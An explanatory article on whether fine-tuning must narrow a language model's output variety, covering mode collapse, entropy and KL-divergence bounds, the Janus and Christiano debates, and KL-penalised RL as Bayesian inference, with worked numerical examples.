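# Whether fine-tuning must narrow a language model's range

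## Fine-tuning as a change of distribution, and the claim that it has a built-in cost

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers usually make one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across trillions of tokens of general text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in roughly the manner of its training data. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, preferences or rewards, so that it answers questions or solves problems instead of just continuing text. The assistants that most people use are fine-tuned models.

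Users and researchers have complained for years that fine-tuning makes a language model narrower. They mean several things by this. A fine-tuned model may give much the same answer every time someone repeats a question. It may solve fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts, or do worse at tasks it wasn't tuned for. The dispute is over whether any of these effects is mathematically unavoidable, or whether they come from the objectives, data and training methods that developers choose.

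### A model with five answers

Take the prompt "Name a prime number below ten". Four answers are right: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose that a base model answers 7 half the time, and gives 2, 3, 5 and the wrong answer 9 an eighth of the time each. Those five probabilities are the model's distribution over answers to this prompt, and every kind of fine-tuning is a way of changing them. An answer that runs to many tokens still has a single probability. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt x and on the tokens before it:

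p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. It raises the likelihood of each answer y* by reducing −log p(y* | x), and the average of that quantity is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the examples. SFT therefore pulls the model towards an even spread if the people who write the examples name the four primes equally often, and towards 7 if they all write 7.

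In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training moves probability towards the answers that score well. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for moving away from the starting model. If a prompt asks for a prime number and raters like 7 slightly better than 3, the reward favours 7, and the penalty keeps some probability on the other primes.

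Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker. In this example, the checker gives a reward of 1 for any of the four primes and a reward of 0 for the answer 9. A model that spreads its answers over the four primes earns an average reward of 1, and so does a model that only outputs 7, so the reward alone gives no basis for preferring either model.

The table sets the base model beside two fine-tuned models that never make a mistake on this prompt.

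| Model | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | Correct | Entropy | KL divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 87.5% | 2 bits | 0 |
| Even | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 100% | 2 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Collapsed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Entropy is the average unpredictability of a distribution's outputs:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The sum is over all possible answers. The result is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. The base model has five possible answers, but it puts so much probability on one of them that its entropy is 2 bits, the same as for a fair draw from four options.

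KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The divergence measures how much more probable p makes each answer than q does, averaged over the answers that p produces. The order of the two models matters. The divergence between the even model and the base model is half a bit when the even model comes first in the formula, as in the table. It is infinite when the base model comes first, because the base model sometimes answers 9 and the even model never does.

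The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives positive probability, {y : p(y) > 0}. In the table, both fine-tuned models have smaller supports than the base model. In real networks, however, the last step of the computation gives every token positive probability, so every possible string is in the support both before and after fine-tuning. For most practical purposes, an answer is still lost if fine-tuning reduces its probability to one in a trillion, because it will never turn up.

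Mode collapse is the concentration of probability on one or a few of many acceptable outputs. In symbols, if A is a large set of acceptable answers to x, the model has collapsed when some small subset S of A has p(S | x) close to 1. Low entropy alone is not enough, because a model that always gives Paris as the capital of France has entropy near zero and is behaving correctly. The model in the table has collapsed because three other answers were equally good.

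### Three claims under one name

People who say that fine-tuning has a built-in cost may be making any of three claims, which do not stand or fall together.

The entropy claim, that fine-tuning must lower a model's entropy, is false. The even model is a counterexample, because its error rate fell to zero while its entropy stayed at exactly 2 bits. If the base model had started with nearly all its probability on 9, training it into the even model would have raised its entropy. Improvement alone therefore doesn't explain a drop in entropy, and the possible causes are the objective, the data and the way training runs. The claim that fine-tuning usually lowers entropy in practice is a separate, empirical one.

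According to the distance claim, a model can gain reward only by moving away from the base model. Some form of this has to be true, because a model with the base model's exact distribution also has its exact average reward. The open questions are how much distance a given gain requires and whether distance does any harm. A model can move away from the base model without losing variety. The even model, for example, has moved half a bit and is, if anything, more varied in its correct answers than the base model.

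The lost-ability claim, which is the strongest, is that a fine-tuned model can no longer do things that its base model could. Testing a single prompt cannot establish this. The collapsed model in the example never answers 3, but it might do so readily if someone asked for a prime other than 7. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the website of the writer Gwern, makes the claim in a strong form. It lists side effects such as turning every poem into a rhyming one, being unable to produce random numbers, and losing the ability to simulate diverse populations. The last would undermine the use of language models as stand-ins for human subjects in psychology or economics. These symptoms could also mean that only the default answer has lost its variety, and that a more specific prompt would bring it back. An experiment would have to vary the prompt to tell which explanation is right.

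### How the complaint began

The phrase "mode collapse" came from work on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model that was prone to it. It caught on as a description of language models in November 2022, when the pseudonymous researcher Janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Janus compared davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions.

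The base model took a different direction each time it was given the prompt "Are bugs real?" text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there was no one answer to this question, often giving the individual tokens of that reply probabilities above 99%. It gave nearly the same reply to "Are AIs real?" Janus at first suspected that the model was overfitting to tuning data that contained many controversial questions with carefully inclusive answers. A second case did not fit that explanation. Janus had the model write a joke story in the style of the forum 4chan, told by a lawyer working for a Google chatbot, and in sample after sample the narrator left just as the story was getting started. OpenAI is unlikely to have tuned the model on anything much like that.

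The cleanest test asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model, davinci, gave fairly uniform probabilities, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, text-davinci-002's top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%. When the prompt described someone reading the result off a fair die, it favoured the highest number. But when Janus framed the task as a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002 produced a relatively flat distribution, flatter than davinci's on the same prompt. This counts against the claim that the ability was lost, at least for random numbers, because the model could still produce an even spread when the prompt wasn't in question-and-answer format.

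Janus also checked whether fine-tuning had the same effect as lowering the temperature. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. If fine-tuning had only sharpened the base model's distribution this way, a higher temperature would undo it exactly. At 1.4 the replies changed very little. At 1.9 they stayed close to the stock answer until they became incoherent, which happened quickly. The number tests also suggest that fine-tuning did more than lower the temperature. Changing the temperature can't reorder the options, and text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to davinci's, except that both favored 42.

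Janus also found collapse in how texts ended. When Janus edited a reply partway through and let the model continue, the continuation fit the edit at first but then drifted back toward the original, in one case ending with an identical final sentence. Janus called such end points attractors.

The best-known attractor in the post came from a different model. Janus heard about it from Paul Christiano, who had led work on RLHF at OpenAI. Christiano's team had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its stories then arrived at a wedding party whatever the prompt, though the team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Janus compared this with published samples from an OpenAI summarising model, also trained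 too hard against a learned reward, whose summaries of different posts followed the same template, including its spelling mistakes.

Janus had originally put "due to RLHF" in the title of *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Later that month, in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus announced that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF, and apologised for helping to spread the error. OpenAI then explained that it had used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that labellers had scored 7 out of 7. The observations still held, but most of them were now evidence about SFT. The wedding parties and the summaries still concerned reinforcement learning, though in both cases training had gone further than its designers wanted. The correction also didn't rule out RLHF's influence on text-davinci-002 completely. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that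 the top-scoring outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those earlier models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have picked up their behaviour through SFT.

### A test of whether RLHF was to blame

By March 2023 OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, which it did train with RLHF, so a direct comparison was possible. A follow-up from Conjecture compared that model with text-davinci-002 and with code-davinci-002, the base model for both. It measured the entropy of the next token on prompts that asked for a random number. Two of the prompts were Janus's own, one was a reworded request, and two imitated a Python session and a command line. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so each entropy had a margin of uncertainty.

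The RLHF model did not collapse onto 97, and the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across the prompts. The SFT model collapsed the most of the three, doing so on both of Janus's prompts. The follow-up also re-ran the lawyer story on davinci, and somebody left in six of those ten samples too, which suggests that Janus had read too much into that example. However, the re-run used a temperature of 0.3, which is low enough to narrow any model's output.

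The follow-up also offered a theoretical reason for the result. RLHF normally carries a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, SFT normally does not, and two distributions that are close in KL divergence cannot differ much in entropy. The last step is correct, but the limit it gives is weak for long answers. If two distributions over N outcomes differ by a total variation of ε (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event), a standard inequality limits the difference in their entropies to ε log(N − 1) + h(ε), where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin with bias ε. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats keeps ε at or below 0.1. For a choice among 101 integers, the entropies can then differ by at most about 0.8 nats, which is a useful limit. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, log N is over 1,000 nats and the limit is above 100 nats, which rules out very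 little. The follow-up acknowledged that the constants might be too large to matter.

One commenter objected that next-token entropy is the wrong thing to measure. A model heading for a wedding party may still have many choices at every word, much as a grandmaster facing a weak player has many good moves that all lead to a win. The entropy of a whole text is the sum of the entropies of its successive tokens, each given the ones before, so free variation in wording is enough to keep it high. The entropy of a feature of the text, such as its topic or ending, can never exceed that of the text itself, but it can be far lower, even zero. Measuring longer stretches would therefore not be enough, because the measure has to depend on meaning, not wording. The follow-up's author had tried this with OpenAI's text embeddings, which represent passages as points in space so that similar passages should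 lie close together, but gave up when similar completions came out far apart.

The commenter's experience also differed from the results of the number tests. text-davinci-003 would write only cheerful verse, while text-davinci-002 changed topic and form easily. Both observations could be right, since a model may give varied integers but write monotonous poems. The experiment shows that RLHF need not produce the particular collapse that made the subject famous, but five prompts with one-token answers are too little evidence to rank RLHF against SFT in general. Its author soon added that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had shown an RLHF model with lower entropy and poorer calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities matched its accuracy less well than before RLHF.

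### What the world's distribution is worth

Jozdien (2022), in *[ASoT] Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, proposed that a base model has learned a distribution over possible worlds, weighted by how well each accounts for the training text. On this view, fine-tuning on consistently polite and neutral text is evidence for a world in which people write like that. Because training gives the new text so much weight, the model's distribution over worlds both shifts and narrows. The stock answer about bugs is then an ordinary reply in the unusual world that fine-tuning has made more likely. This description fits Janus's cases well, though Jozdien was only moderately confident in it. It does not show that narrowing is unavoidable, since giving the same weight to varied text would move the model towards variety.

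In January 2023, Christiano (2023) defended his 2017–2020 work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. Among other criticisms, he rejected the claim that RLHF is less safe than imitating people or prompting a base model. Jozdien objected in the comments that a base model's outputs reflect real-world probabilities, which gives some assurance about what it will produce, and that RLHF removes this assurance. Jozdien also argued that making one thing rarer, such as rude conversation, changes whatever the model associates with it in ways nobody designed, so the tuned model learns the distribution of the same world "but nicer" instead of the actual world.

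Christiano agreed that models lose entropy across a wide range of domains, calling this "clearly true and intentional", and said that turning up the temperature would not bring the entropy back. But he disputed the further conclusions about how RLHF changes behaviour, which seemed to him to rest on cherry-picked or misleading examples, to have no data behind them, or never to have been stated explicitly. He also said that almost all the differences under discussion came from supervised fine-tuning, and that he could not see what safety property a model loses when it predicts human demonstrators instead of internet text.

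Christiano had already explained, in a comment on Janus's post, why anyone would intend such a loss. Suppose a user asks whether something is true, and the model gives it a probability of 80%. A faithful sampler of possible worlds says yes four times in five and no the rest of the time, with an entropy of about 0.72 bits. A good assistant says "probably" every time, which has zero entropy but tells the user more in each answer. The loss of randomness is harder to justify this way when the user asks for random numbers, and Christiano treated that as a real limitation. The reward model scores one answer at a time, so the scores don't reflect whether the model has already said 97 a hundred times. Learning to randomise from such scores might take orders of magnitude more labels.

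Jozdien conceded that everything in the objection applied to supervised fine-tuning too, and worried about RLHF mainly because developers seemed likely to scale it up. The two still disagreed on the substance. Christiano said that if rippling side effects were supposed to lead to catastrophe, he wanted either the argument spelled out or more direct evidence. A tuned model departs from the distribution of its training text by construction, and the 80% example shows that the departure can be an improvement. Jozdien made one claim that went beyond this difference in distribution, which was that a base model must simulate many kinds of process about equally well, whereas a tuned one can get better at some at the expense of others far from its tuning data. This is a form of the lost-ability claim, and an experiment could test it, but neither side had run one.

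## What a higher success rate must cost under any training method

Christiano and Jozdien were arguing about how particular models behave, but some limits on fine-tuning hold for any model and training method because they follow from probability alone. Suppose a prompt has N possible answers, of which K are good and the rest are bad. Let π be the model's policy, meaning its distribution over those answers, and let C be its success rate, the total probability that π gives to good answers. Raising C lowers the maximum entropy π can have once the model does better than a random guess. Raising C also forces π to move some minimum distance from the base model.

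### A ceiling on entropy

Think of drawing an answer in two steps. The first step settles whether the answer will be good, which happens with probability C. The second picks one answer from the good group or from the bad group. The entropies of the steps add up:

H(π) = h(C) + C × H(good) + (1 − C) × H(bad)

Here h(C) = −C log C − (1 − C) log(1 − C) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability C, while H(good) and H(bad) are the entropies of π within each group. A choice among K options has an entropy of at most log K, which it reaches when all K are equally likely. The same goes for the N − K bad answers, so

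H(π) ≤ h(C) + C log K + (1 − C) log(N − K)

A policy reaches this ceiling if it spreads probability C evenly over the K good answers and the remaining 1 − C evenly over the N − K bad ones. The slope of the ceiling is log[(1 − C)K / (C(N − K))], which is zero at C = K/N, the success rate of a uniform guess. The ceiling there is log N, the most entropy that any distribution over N answers can have. As the success rate rises above K/N, the ceiling falls, reaching log K when C = 1.

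How much it falls depends on how rare good answers are. The table gives the ceiling in bits for N = 1,000.

| Success rate | 10 good answers | 500 good answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.97 | 9.05 |
| 0.5 | 7.64 | 9.97 |
| 0.9 | 4.45 | 9.43 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 8.97 |

If 10 of 1,000 possible answers are good, going from a uniform guess to certain success lowers the maximum possible entropy by 6.64 bits. If 500 are good, the maximum falls by only one bit, because the model has to rule out only half the answers.

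Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, state this bound as their Theorem 2.1, for training with a right-or-wrong reward. They use it to argue that a model needs to find many different correct solutions during training, since the same gain in success lowers the ceiling more when K is small. Their appendix gives the drop between success rates c₁ and c₂ as

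h(c₁) − h(c₂) + (c₂ − c₁) log[(N − K)/K]

The main text of the paper mistakenly has log(N/K) in the last term. With 500 good answers out of 1,000, this would make the drop needed for certain success 1.5 bits instead of one. The paper also describes the drop as inversely proportional to K, but it depends on K only through a logarithm. When good answers are rare, having ten times as many reduces the drop by a roughly fixed number of bits.

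Jiang and colleagues make a more important mistake when they conclude that "the entropy necessarily drops when the expected reward increases", because their proof shows only that the ceiling on entropy drops. The conclusion follows if the policy always has the maximum entropy its success rate allows, as they assume, but nothing in a right-or-wrong reward selects such a policy. Their experiments show that success and entropy need not move in opposite directions. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version in which a stronger model guides the choice of a few uncertain tokens. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the guided version scored 81.4 on the MATH benchmark, against 76.8 for the ordinary version, and it settled at slightly higher entropy in the training run they plot.

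The bound also depends on what N counts. A real network gives every string positive probability, so Jiang and colleagues count only answers above a small probability threshold. This keeps N manageable, but N and K then change during training as answers cross the threshold, and the excluded strings may together hold a lot of probability when answers are long. Counting every string up to some length makes the bound exact, but raises the ceiling so high that a real model will usually be far below it. One can also count final answers instead of whole texts. An arithmetic problem has one right final answer, so K = 1 and the ceiling on the entropy of the final answer falls to zero when the success rate reaches 100%, though there may still be an enormous number of ways to write out a correct solution.

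Entropy also has a lower limit. Since H(good) and H(bad) cannot be negative, H(π) is at least h(C), and a model that uses only one good answer and one bad one has exactly that entropy. *ACPO* (2026) gives upper and lower limits on the entropy of a single token choice, treating the most likely token as the only good one. Its upper limit is the ceiling above with K = 1, and its lower limit is −log C, which is looser than h(C) when C is above a half.

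If 10 of 1,000 possible answers are good, a model that succeeds 1% of the time can have anywhere from 0.08 to 9.97 bits of entropy, and one that succeeds 90% of the time can have anywhere from 0.47 to 4.45 bits. The second range lies inside the first, so entropy could rise or fall as success goes from 1% to 90%.

### A floor on distance

Now let π₀ be the base model and p its success rate on the same prompt. KL divergence splits in the same way as entropy. The fine-tuned model gives each good answer a probability equal to C times that answer's share of the good group, and the base model gives it p times its share there. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is therefore log(C/p) plus a term that depends only on the shares. Doing the same for the bad answers and averaging over π gives

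D(π‖π₀) = d(C‖p) + C × D(good) + (1 − C) × D(bad)

d(C‖p) = C log(C/p) + (1 − C) log[(1 − C)/(1 − p)]

D(good) and D(bad) are the KL divergences between the two models' shares within the good group and within the bad group. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this split with the base model as the first argument, and the algebra is the same in either order. KL divergence is never negative, so the distance from the base model is at least d(C‖p). *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same lower bound from the data processing inequality, a general result that discarding detail about outcomes cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Here the discarded detail is everything about an answer except whether it is good.

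Raising a model's success rate from one in ten to nine in ten requires a KL divergence of at least 2.54 bits from the base model. Making it succeed every time requires at least log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the base model's success rate. That minimum is 3.32 bits for this model and about 20 bits for one that starts at one success in a million.

One simple procedure is to sample from the base model until a good answer turns up and discard the rest, which takes 1/p draws on average. The answers kept follow the base model's distribution, restricted to the good group and rescaled. Every good answer becomes 1/p times as likely, so the divergence is exactly log(1/p). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls d(C‖p) the "divergence cost" of a success rate and proves that this filtered distribution is the only always-correct distribution at the minimum divergence from the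 base model. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use this distribution as an explicit training target.

Lower success rates work in the same way. Multiplying the probability of every good answer by C/p and that of every bad answer by (1 − C)/(1 − p) leaves the shares within each group unchanged, so D(good) and D(bad) are both zero and the model's distance from the base model is exactly the floor. The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also has this form when the reward is simply right or wrong. If C is higher than p, every good answer becomes more likely than in the base model, including the rare ones. The smallest change that improves the success rate on a prompt, measured by distance, therefore loses no good answer to that prompt.

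In the prime-number example from the previous section, the base model was right seven times in eight. Making it right every time requires moving it at least log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits, and any movement beyond that is optional.

| Always-correct model | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | KL divergence from base | Of which required | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | 1.66 bits |
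| Even | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 bits | 0.19 bits | 2 bits |
| Collapsed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 0 bits |

The collapsed model is more than five times as far from the base model as it needs to be to reach its accuracy. Dropping good answers adds to this distance, although distance is sometimes given as the reason fine-tuned models lose variety. A model that stayed as close as possible to the base model at the same accuracy would keep the good answers in their original proportions.

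The required distance can also be small on average. Because d is a convex function of the two rates together, its average over many prompts is at least its value at the average success rates. Doubling a model's average accuracy from 30% to 60% therefore gives a lower bound of only 0.28 bits per answer, regardless of answer length. The true minimum may be much higher, particularly if the gains come on prompts where the base model nearly always failed.

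The divergences above put the fine-tuned model first. With the base model first, the minimum divergence is p log(p/C) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − C)], which grows without limit as C approaches 1. Whether the minimum stays finite when success is certain therefore depends partly on the order, but in both orders a higher success rate requires more divergence.

### Fine-tuning that raises entropy

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, argues that entropy falls because training raises the probability of whatever worked, which concentrates the distribution and so lowers entropy "by definition". This is the entropy claim from the previous section, and it fails badly when a base model favours a mistake.

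Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.9 to one bad answer and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over ten good ones. Its entropy is 0.80 bits. Fine-tuning that removes the bad answer and keeps the good ones in proportion gives each good answer a probability of 0.1, which raises the entropy to 3.32 bits. The success rate rises from 10% to 100%, at the minimum distance of 3.32 bits. If there are 989 other bad answers that the model never gives, this is the earlier case of ten good answers in 1,000. The ceiling then falls from 9.76 bits to 3.32, while the model's entropy roughly quadruples. The entropy can rise because the base model put most of its probability on one bad answer, which kept it far below the ceiling.

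A small training step shows when the guide's explanation does hold. Let training take a small fraction ε of probability from all answers in proportion and give it to one answer y. Entropy then changes at the rate

dH/dε = −log π(y) − H(π)

The first term is the surprise of seeing y, and H(π) is the average surprise over all answers. Reinforcing y therefore raises entropy if y is more surprising than average and lowers it if y is less surprising. In the counterexample, each good answer starts with a surprise of 6.64 bits and the average is 0.80, so reinforcing any of them raises entropy. In the prime-number example, the average is 2 bits, so reinforcing 7 (1 bit) lowers entropy and reinforcing 3 (3 bits) raises it.

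*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) finds a similar pattern for tokens. It sorts updates by whether the token's old probability was high (above 0.7) or low (at most 0.3), and by whether the update raised or lowered it. Two of the four kinds of update reduce entropy and two increase it. A model will lose entropy if training mostly reinforces answers it already favours, as the guide predicts, but whether this happens depends on which answers succeed and how likely they were beforehand.

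For filtering, the direction depends on how varied the two groups are. Removing all the bad answers raises entropy when

H(good) − H(bad) > h(p)/(1 − p)

In the counterexample, the left side is 3.32 bits and the right side is 0.52, so entropy rises. In the prime-number example, the left side is 1.66 bits and the right side is 4.35, so filtering lowers entropy from 2 bits to 1.66. The four primes still keep exactly the same odds relative to one another. Filtering removes only the wrong answer and the uncertainty over whether it would appear.

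In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues raised entropy by fine-tuning real models. They first asked three instruction-tuned models 1,000 times each for a random number between 1 and 10. Llama-2-13B-chat put over 60% of its probability on 5, and its answers had an entropy of 1.07 nats out of a possible 2.30. They then used supervised fine-tuning with all ten numbers as equally weighted targets. The weights they trained were added to the model and amounted to less than 0.1% of its parameters. Entropy rose to 2.29 nats for Llama-2-13B-chat, from 1.16 to 2.28 for Gemma-7B-instruct, and from 1.88 to 2.30 for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

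The effect extended beyond lists that the models could memorise. After training on a sample of 200 American baby names, Llama-2 produced 490 different names in 1,000 requests, up from 129, and most of its outputs were not among the training targets. Models trained on five kinds of random choice also gave more varied answers on a sixth kind, such as naming a fruit, that was left out of training. All three models had already been instruction-tuned, so some of the gain may have restored variety that the earlier tuning removed. The experiment therefore does not show that a base model would gain as much, although Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-2, a base model, is also far from uniform when a prompt describes rolling a 20-sided die.

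### Variety among good answers

Raising a model's success rate moves its output distribution away from the base model's and, above the rate of a uniform guess, lowers the maximum entropy it can have. Its actual entropy has to fall only if the base model's entropy is above the maximum at the new success rate. For example, if a prompt has 1,000 possible answers, ten of them good, the maximum entropy at a success rate of 0.9 is 4.45 bits. Raising a base model with 6 bits of entropy to that success rate must therefore reduce its entropy by at least 1.55 bits. A base model's entropy can easily be above the new maximum when it spreads its probability over many different mistakes.

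A model's total entropy can fall while it keeps all its variety among good answers, or gains some, because the limit on H(good) is log K at every success rate. A drop in total entropy is therefore weak evidence of the kind of narrowing that users complain about. Comparing the spread of good answers before and after training would be better evidence.

A right-or-wrong reward does not preserve that spread, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also points out, but a different objective can. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes penalizing changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers, but not changes in the success rate or in wrong answers. The best policy under this objective always succeeds and keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers, so it is again the filtered distribution.

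The paper tests the penalty on a small network that chooses from a finite list of actions, several of them correct for each input. It compares the new penalty with alternatives that include no penalty and penalties on entropy or on the whole distribution. For each method, the researchers chose the penalty strength that brought final accuracy closest to 96%. With the new penalty, more of the correct actions appeared in 64 samples, and their shares stayed much closer to the original ones. The second result is unsurprising, because the penalty controls those shares. The setting is also far simpler than a language model, since the network trained on exact expected rewards instead of samples. But the methods reached similar accuracy with different amounts of variety, so the success rate cannot have determined how much variety was lost.

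## The distribution that KL-penalised training aims at

In RLHF, and in many versions of RLVR, developers maximise average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The reference model is the one training starts from, either a base model or one already fine-tuned. This objective has an exact solution, the tilted distribution, so one can work out how varied a model would be if training succeeded perfectly. Some researchers have taken the formula as a reason to think the penalty protects variety, while others have taken it as proof that the objective destroys it.

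### Deriving the tilted distribution

Write π₀ for the reference model and R(y) for the reward of answer y to a fixed prompt. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward and the second is D(π‖π₀), measured in nats. To find the best policy, start by building a distribution out of the reference model and the reward:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

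Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

R(y) = β log [π\*(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z

Now put this expression for R(y) into the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β D(π‖π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so the tilted distribution π\* is the only optimal policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of this kind. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, setting the objective's derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero and solving.

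At the optimum, R(y) − β log [π\*(y)/π₀(y)] has the same value, β log Z, for every answer. The subtracted term grows as an answer becomes more common relative to the reference model, and probability stops shifting between answers when differences in this term offset the differences in reward. Unlike the reward scores that Christiano worried about in the case of random numbers, the KL penalty depends on how often the policy already gives an answer. But it compares that frequency with the reference model's, so it pulls towards an even spread only if the reference model's distribution was already even.

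In the prime-number example, with a reward of 1 for a prime and 0 for the answer 9, tilting multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). At β = 1 the odds rise from 7:1 to about 19:1, a success rate of 95%. At β = 0.1 the model is wrong about 6.5 times in a million. At both settings, the answer 7 stays exactly four times as likely as the answer 3.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) first consider training without a KL penalty. The policy that maximises average reward then produces only the text with the highest reward, or only the tied texts if several share it.

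Korbak and colleagues called this distribution collapse. They argued that neither better exploration nor a better reward would cure it, because even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would lead to a policy that repeats the single best text. They saw value in a full distribution even for tasks like translation, where a user might want only the best answer, because it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and because a model's single most likely output is often poor. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis, tracing the pressure towards collapse to the averaging of reward and treating the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully.

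Korbak and colleagues showed that training with the KL penalty amounts to Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and then rescales. The tilted distribution does the same, with the reference model as the prior and exp(R(y)/β) as the likelihood. Suppose that R(y) is the logarithm of the probability that text y is inoffensive, and that β = 1. The tilted distribution is then the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If one text has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and another has a 45% chance, conditioning doubles the probability of the first relative to the second, and both remain possible.

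Korbak and colleagues concluded that the Bayesian view explains how penalised training keeps the original model's fluency and diversity. As evidence, they noted that maximising reward without a divergence term makes language models degenerate, while generative distributional control, which minimises divergence from a target distribution without using reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to penalised training. They therefore attributed the success of RLHF to the divergence. The comparison is a good argument for having a target distribution, but it doesn't show that the target is varied.

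"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" separates choosing a target distribution from training a network to match it. Developers choose the target through the reward, the reference model and the weight of the KL penalty, β. This distinction helps explain why a fine-tuned model is narrow, since the target may have been narrow or training may have failed to match a broad one.

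In the Bayesian reading, β sets the strength of the evidence, and strong enough evidence can make the posterior, which is the training target, as narrow as one likes. Since exp(R/β) is exp(R) raised to the power 1/β, setting β to 0.01 is like observing the same evidence a hundred times. In the example of offensive text, it is as though a hundred independent readers had all passed the text, and the factor of two between the two texts becomes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

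This result describes the distribution that penalised training converges to, but real runs may stop before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model reaches a given KL divergence.

### How sharply the target peaks

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked whether the policy that solves the penalised problem perfectly is a varied one. Their main tool was the ratio between the probabilities of two answers a and b. The constant Z cancels, so

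π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × exp{[R(a) − R(b)] / β}

If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, only the exponential factor remains. For a reward gap of 0.1, the factor is 1.1 at β = 1, 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the factor is about 2.7 × 10⁴³.

To see how such factors affect variety, suppose a reference model gives 1,000 answers equal probability. One answer has a reward of 1.0 and the other 999 have 0.9. The table shows the best answer's probability at the optimum. The last column is for a penalty with the reference model first in the KL divergence.

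| β | Factor for a gap of 0.1 | Best answer's share, penalty D(π‖π₀) | Best answer's share, penalty D(π₀‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 3.2% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | over 99.99% | 99.0% |

Under the usual penalty, entropy stays near its starting value of 9.97 bits as β falls to 0.1, then drops to 0.69 bits at β = 0.01. The exponential magnifies the difference between rewards of 0.9 and 1.0, even if that difference matters little to a user or comes from an error in the reward model. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward, since multiplying every reward by ten changes the target in the same way as dividing β by ten.

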